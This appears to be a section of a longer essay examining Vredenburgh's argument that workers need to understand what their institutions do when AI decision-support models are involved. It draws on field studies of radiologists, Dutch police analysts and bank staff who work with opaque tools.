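
Most staff who use a decision-support model had no say in its target. An investigator at the benefits office still has to decide how to treat the people the model flags, and what to think of the office she works for. Vredenburgh argues that she can do neither well unless she understands what the office does and what it is for, and that this understanding is valuable in itself. But Vredenburgh thinks staff can usually gain this understanding without knowing how the model works.

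### A just society that nobody understands

Vredenburgh begins with a thought experiment. People in an unjust society ask an oracle that is never wrong whether their society will become just. The oracle says it will within five years. Five years later, a central algorithm distributes benefits and burdens and administers the laws. It is too complex for anyone but the oracle to understand. Because they trust the oracle, the citizens know their society is just, but they don't know what makes it just. Vredenburgh expects many readers to find something objectionable about this society, even though it treats nobody unjustly.

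Her explanation is that the citizens can't form an appropriate practical orientation. This is the reflective stance, such as endorsement or opposition, that a person takes towards the institutions they live and work in. It affects what people do as well as what they believe, so someone who rejects an institution may protest or leave. The stance is appropriate if it fits what the institution is like. For example, a teacher has reason to endorse a school system that gives children equal opportunities, and to oppose one that preserves unjust class differences.

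On Vredenburgh's reading of Hegel, people are fully free only if their institutions secure their freedom and they can see that those institutions deserve their endorsement. People who are systematically prevented from seeing what their institutions are like suffer from what she calls subjective alienation. This can happen even in a good society.

The thought experiment is weaker than it looks, because it is hard to imagine trusting the oracle completely. Readers may object to the algorithm because a real one could go wrong without anyone noticing. In that case, understanding would be valuable only as a safeguard. Vredenburgh also compares the citizens to someone whose friend only pretends to like them. This comparison supports her view better because most people would want to know the truth even if they gained nothing else.

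### Why a job description is not enough

Her argument about work can be set out in five steps.

1. Work takes up a large part of people's lives, and they can't help taking some stance towards their workplace.
2. The rules of a role don't settle every case, so people have to fill the gaps with their own view of how to do the job well.
3. To do this properly, they need a stance that rests on an understanding of what the institution does and whether it is good.
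4. They can rarely see this directly, so they need explanations.
5. Understanding is part of having such a stance, not just a way of getting one. Explanations that supply it are therefore valuable in themselves.

Ms Meyer's case shows why the second step is plausible. No rule sets how long the investigator should wait for bank statements that burned in a fire. If the office exists to get money to people who are entitled to it, the investigator might accept other evidence. If it exists mainly to cut spending, she may have to decide whether to go along with that.

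The fourth step rests on the division of labour. Each employee sees only a small part of an organisation, and a dull or unpleasant job can serve a good purpose. The fifth step is the easiest to dispute, because the example of the bank statements seems to show only that understanding is useful. Vredenburgh would answer that a person who endorses an institution for reasons she understands has a different attitude from someone who endorses it out of habit. A reader who isn't convinced can still accept that staff need these explanations to act well, which is enough for most practical purposes.

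An affirmative explanation shows why some feature of an institution is good. Pupils who learn why the state makes children attend school can see the point of being there. An undermining explanation shows that an institution does something bad, whatever its designers intended. Vredenburgh borrows the philosopher Sally Haslanger's example of a school district that failed pupils who were late more than nine times in a term. The district wanted to improve attendance, but the rule mostly hurt poorer pupils, who depended on buses that were often late.

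Knowing this gives a teacher in the district a reason to overlook a late arrival, though it doesn't make the district a better employer. *Alienation and the AI-Driven Workplace*, a one-page summary of the argument, frames the teacher's question as how to be good at the job in an oppressive society.

Vredenburgh asks only that institutions make explanations available to those who want them. Making sure everyone understood them would take too many resources, and some people would rather spend their time on other things.

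### Why she thinks opaque models are a lesser threat

Vredenburgh argues for understanding, but concludes that technical opacity, meaning complexity that even experts can't understand, is not the most serious threat. If a system serves a bad end, the details of its calculations make no difference. For example, people don't need to know how American insurers set their prices to know why it is wrong that healthcare is not widely available.

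Where details do matter, Vredenburgh thinks functional transparency is usually enough. In Indiana, knowing the rule about "failure to cooperate" was enough to suggest what the welfare system was for, and reading the code would have added little. She takes the facts of this case from Virginia Eubanks's 2018 book *Automating Inequality*.

Indiana is a favourable example because the rule fits in one sentence. Like Vredenburgh's examples of bail and health insurance, it also involves an undermining explanation, which gives people reason to oppose a system. One bad fact can be enough for that. An affirmative explanation has to justify endorsing the system, so a caseworker would need to know that nothing important is wrong with how it treats people, and the general rule may not be enough to show this. Technical opacity is therefore probably a greater obstacle to affirmative explanations than Vredenburgh's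 examples suggest.

### Isolation and loss of control

Vredenburgh worries more about isolation. Online platforms can divide a project into tiny tasks and send each to a different worker. People who label pictures may not know that they are building an image database, let alone what it is for. They also can't see whether some social groups appear in it too often. Most never meet a colleague or manager they could ask. She acknowledges that platform workers help each other more than one might expect, for example by sharing tips in online forums.

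She also worries that workers lose control when a measure replaces the purpose it was meant to serve. American teachers, for example, complain that standardised tests reduce good teaching to good test results. She names four properties of AI that encourage this. The table applies them to a company that uses a model to choose new employees.

| Property | Effect | In hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | The model finds new patterns, which change the rules for decisions | The company starts to favour a trait that nobody had looked for |
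| Formal language | Developers need data that a computer can process, so they use a proxy | "Will stay" becomes "will stay for at least five years" |
| Optimisation | The model serves one goal or a few | Other qualities of a good employee no longer count |
| Scale | One model can decide for a whole organisation or industry | Every branch hires the same kind of person |

Vredenburgh doesn't think any of these is bad in itself. They become a problem when people start to value the proxy for its own sake, as when American universities built better athletic facilities to climb a ranking. An employee who still cares about the original purpose then acts against her own judgement, while others adopt the measure and stop asking what it is for.

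Managers can also use software to steer people without giving reasons. Uber, for example, did not show drivers the destination or fare before they accepted a ride. Workers know whom to ask about a manager's unexplained order, but they may have nobody to ask about an automatic prompt.

Vredenburgh concedes that unsupervised learning can produce "semantically uninterpretable" concepts, and that people can't fit such concepts into their understanding of their role. This is hard to reconcile with her view of technical opacity, because here the model's own categories are an obstacle to explanation.

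### When the purpose depends on the category

Vredenburgh takes the term functional transparency from the philosopher Kathleen Creel, whose *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* distinguishes it from two other kinds of knowledge. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the system's algorithm, and run transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, with particular data and hardware. A person can have any one of these without the others. In Allegheny County, someone could have known the whole scoring formula without knowing that a fault was setting inputs to zero.

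Creel says that with a deep neural network "we lack functional transparency". Developers know the algorithm that trained the network, but not how the trained network arrives at its classifications. Vredenburgh relies on this second kind of knowledge when a system's purpose doesn't settle the matter, but it may not be available for the most complex models.

The missing knowledge matters only if it could change a worker's view of her job. Suppose benefits offices in two towns use the same neural network, and each month it flags 100 applicants in each town because of Ms Meyer's category. In the town with plenty of housing, 80 of them have an undeclared partner and 20 are sleeping on friends' sofas. In the town with a housing shortage, the numbers are reversed.

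Both offices say they are looking for overpayments, and investigators in both know the general rule that the network flags files resembling those that past investigators marked. But in the town with a housing shortage, investigators spend most of their time questioning people who have lost their homes. An investigator could reasonably endorse the checks in one town and oppose them in the other, but she couldn't work out which town she was in from the stated purpose and the general rule.

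A defender of Vredenburgh could reply that the investigator needs better statistics rather than a better understanding of the network. If the office counted who was flagged and what happened to them, she would see the difference. This is a good reply, because an institution's results are often a more reliable guide to what it does than its internal workings are. But someone would have to think of counting people who sleep on sofas, since a table by age and nationality might look the same in both towns. To discover that group, someone has to read the flagged files or talk to the applicants. Staff therefore need some idea of which cases a learned category picks out, although they don't need to understand the calculation that produces it.

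Sometimes the missing knowledge is about the data. Creel gives the example of scores that use earlier arrests to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. If the police are more likely to arrest members of one racial group for the same crime, the scores will reflect this, and people won't be able to see it by inspecting the algorithm or the code. A court officer who knows that more arrests mean a higher score may think the rule is sensible until she learns how the police make arrests.

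Even a rule that staff can state may make no sense to them. Vredenburgh cites the legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, who pointed out in 2018 that developers tend to use machine learning where they have no good causal theory, so the patterns it finds are often neither causal nor intuitive. For example, a recruiter could know that a hiring model gives higher scores for certain facial movements and still have no idea why those movements should count as a reason to hire someone.

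### Radiologists who checked an opaque tool

Field studies can show how people cope with models they don't understand. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied 40 radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital. They spent more than 500 hours there over ten months and recorded over 1,000 diagnoses. The radiologists formed their own view of a case before opening the tool's result, which came without reasons. In most of the cases observed, that result differed from the radiologist's view.

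| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's result | Circles on a CT scan | Shapes on a mammogram | An age in years and months |
| Main evidence to check it against | Many thin, adjustable images of the chest | Eight images and the patient's records | One X-ray of the hand and a textbook |
| Usual response to a disagreement | Investigated it and often changed the diagnosis | Took a brief look and dismissed it | Looked again and kept the first answer |

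The lung radiologists enlarged the marked area, changed the contrast and compared it with older scans. One found that the tool had marked three spots he had not. He examined each, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. He never learned why the tool had marked them, but he could check whether they were nodules, small growths that may be cancer.

The breast radiologists had less than three minutes for each patient on average, and most thought the tool wasted their time. In the bone-age department, the tool gave results such as 11 years and 8 months, while the radiologists compared each X-ray with textbook pictures one year apart. The radiologists couldn't work out how the tool reached such precise answers. Its developers could have added a display showing which parts of the X-ray mattered most, but the hospital's version didn't have one.

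Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that professionals investigate a tool's results when it offers something they lack, they have enough time, and they have other rich evidence to consult. The lung department differed from the others in more than one of these ways, so the study can't show which mattered most. The researchers also had no data on long-term health outcomes, so they couldn't tell whose patients did better, and the breast radiologists may have been right to dismiss most of the marks.

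The lung radiologists' success supports Vredenburgh. They worked thoughtfully with a tool they couldn't inspect, and nothing suggests they were unsure what their work was for. But all three tools used categories that medicine already had. A radiologist can look at a marked spot and decide whether it is a nodule. She couldn't do that with a pattern such as Glyph's I87, because nobody has established what would count as an example of it.

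*Critical Engagement* (2025) defends a stronger requirement, that medical practitioners should be able to understand how a model reaches its recommendations. It argues that engaging critically with the recommendations helps practitioners decide whether to change their minds and improves their practice. The lung radiologists were able to decide whether to change their minds without this understanding. The case for it is stronger when the aim is to learn, because a circle on a scan shows a doctor what she missed but not what to look for in the next patient.

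Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol want a clear separation between what AI does and what radiologists do, according to *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology* quotes Topol as saying that several recent studies of generative AI have not shown the expected benefits of combining it with physicians. Separate roles would spare radiologists many unexplained disagreements with AI. But if a hospital divided the work so finely that nobody followed a patient's whole diagnosis, it could create the isolation that Vredenburgh describes.

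### Police staff who had to supply the reasons

*Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (Waardenburg, 2021) describes what happened when one group of employees had to explain a model's predictions to another. Waardenburg did 31 months of fieldwork with the Dutch police, who used a model called the Crime Anticipation System to predict where and when crimes such as burglary were most likely in the coming week. The system was a logistic regression with 47 variables, 19 about the local population and 28 about crime, and it showed high-risk areas as coloured squares on a map.

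The police managers who planned patrols hardly looked at the map. They left it to intelligence officers, back-office staff who had previously searched databases on behalf of colleagues. At first, these officers copied all the predictions into a document, which took 168 menu selections a week. The managers found the resulting lists too long and vague to use.

The data scientists wanted the officers to add likely causes. One suggested that drug users might commit a predicted burglary, or that the houses might have poor locks. But they didn't think the officers needed to understand the model. The officers disagreed and asked how much recent weeks counted compared with earlier years. They also asked patrol officers about the locks, parking and street lighting in the predicted areas. One said he still had to guess why a square had turned red and then find a recommendation to match.

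Waardenburg reports that some officers lost trust in the predictions and came to believe they should replace them with their own alternatives. A manager who never looked at the map would have had trouble telling how much of a recommendation came from the model. The suggested causes could also mislead. Poor locks may well explain a burglary, but they probably did not explain the model's prediction, which was based on population figures and crime records.

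Waardenburg attributes the officers' difficulties to the opacity of machine learning, which she says affected even the data scientists. This seems overstated for a logistic regression. One officer asked for just the top three variables behind each prediction. The data scientists could have written a program to calculate and display them by comparing each square with an average one, as in Ms Meyer's SHAP shares.

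The organisation of the work was a bigger obstacle. The data scientists worked in a different building and held organised meetings with the intelligence officers only about twice a year. Greif points out in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that people use "transparency" both for a property of AI systems and for what a person is in a position to know. The police model was fairly transparent as a system, but the officers were in a poor position to understand it. This supports Vredenburgh's view that isolation can matter more than technical opacity.

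But a list of three variables would not have told managers why someone was likely to burgle those houses or how to prevent it. *Seeing without knowing* questions the common assumption that people who can see inside a system can also understand and govern it. The intelligence officers would still have needed the patrol officers' local knowledge. A police force could now have a language model write a likely cause beside each square, but without that knowledge the model's explanations would still be guesses, though more fluent ones.

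### Explaining a decision that someone else made

For other jobs, Vredenburgh's standard seems too low. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers who used AI systems in healthcare, finance and management. The clinicians made the final decisions themselves. In finance, automated systems approved or refused loans, and bank staff had to tell customers the result. The loan systems go beyond decision support because the staff no longer make the decision.

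One loan officer had two customers who were friends in very similar circumstances. The system approved one and refused the other, and he could only apologize, not explain why. Two branch managers said the system missed the circumstances behind some bankruptcies, such as a natural disaster, and gave them few ways to add this information.

These employees presumably knew what a bank is for and might well have endorsed its general lending policy, but they didn't know the reasons for a particular refusal, which their job required them to give. Vredenburgh's premise about roles therefore supports a stronger conclusion than the one she draws. Someone who has to explain individual decisions can't do this well if she knows only the system's purpose and general rules. The customer may also have a legal right to the reasons.

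The interviews with workers whose shifts and tasks were set by software fit Vredenburgh's view better. A crew member at a multinational chain wondered why the software always assigned one colleague to the bar. He suspected that it favoured faster workers but had no way to find out. Knowing the general rule would have helped him much more than knowing the reason for one morning's assignment. He also missed talking to managers and colleagues, because the software had taken over much of the coordination.

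Lee and colleagues interviewed only five or six people in each field, so they can't show how common these problems are. Each field also had its own kind of system, so some of the differences may come from the industry rather than from who makes the decision.

### Whether people are easier to understand

In 2019 the philosopher John Zerilli and others asked whether people hold algorithms to a double standard. They argued that human decision-makers are opaque too, and that we usually accept an account of their beliefs and aims without asking what happened in their brains. This applies to the institutions described here, since Amsterdam's past investigators judged subjectively which files were worth investigating, and Danish caseworkers deliberately kept their real categories out of the records. Removing a model would not by itself make such an office easier to understand.

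But people can question a colleague. Lebovitz and colleagues found that radiologists regularly resolved disagreements by asking about each other's reasoning, which they could not do with the tools. A colleague may give a reason she made up afterwards, but she can also take in a new fact and change her mind. Language models have narrowed this difference, since they can answer follow-up questions, but experiments by Mayne and colleagues showed that a model's answers are an incomplete guide to what it will do next.

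In a later article on AI and bureaucratic discretion, Vredenburgh compares AI systems in public offices to street-level bureaucrats, the officials who apply general policies to particular people. She argues that the systems often resemble indifferent bureaucrats. A single system can also spread that indifference through a whole administration. Uniformity has advantages, because Ms Meyer's chances should not depend on who opens her file. But one of ten investigators might have asked why so many applicants had recently moved, whereas a single model repeats the same judgement in every case.

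Ms Meyer's investigator still has some discretion, because she can close the file. To use that discretion well, she has to know that the network receives the date of a move but not the reason for it. The office could tell her this in one sentence.
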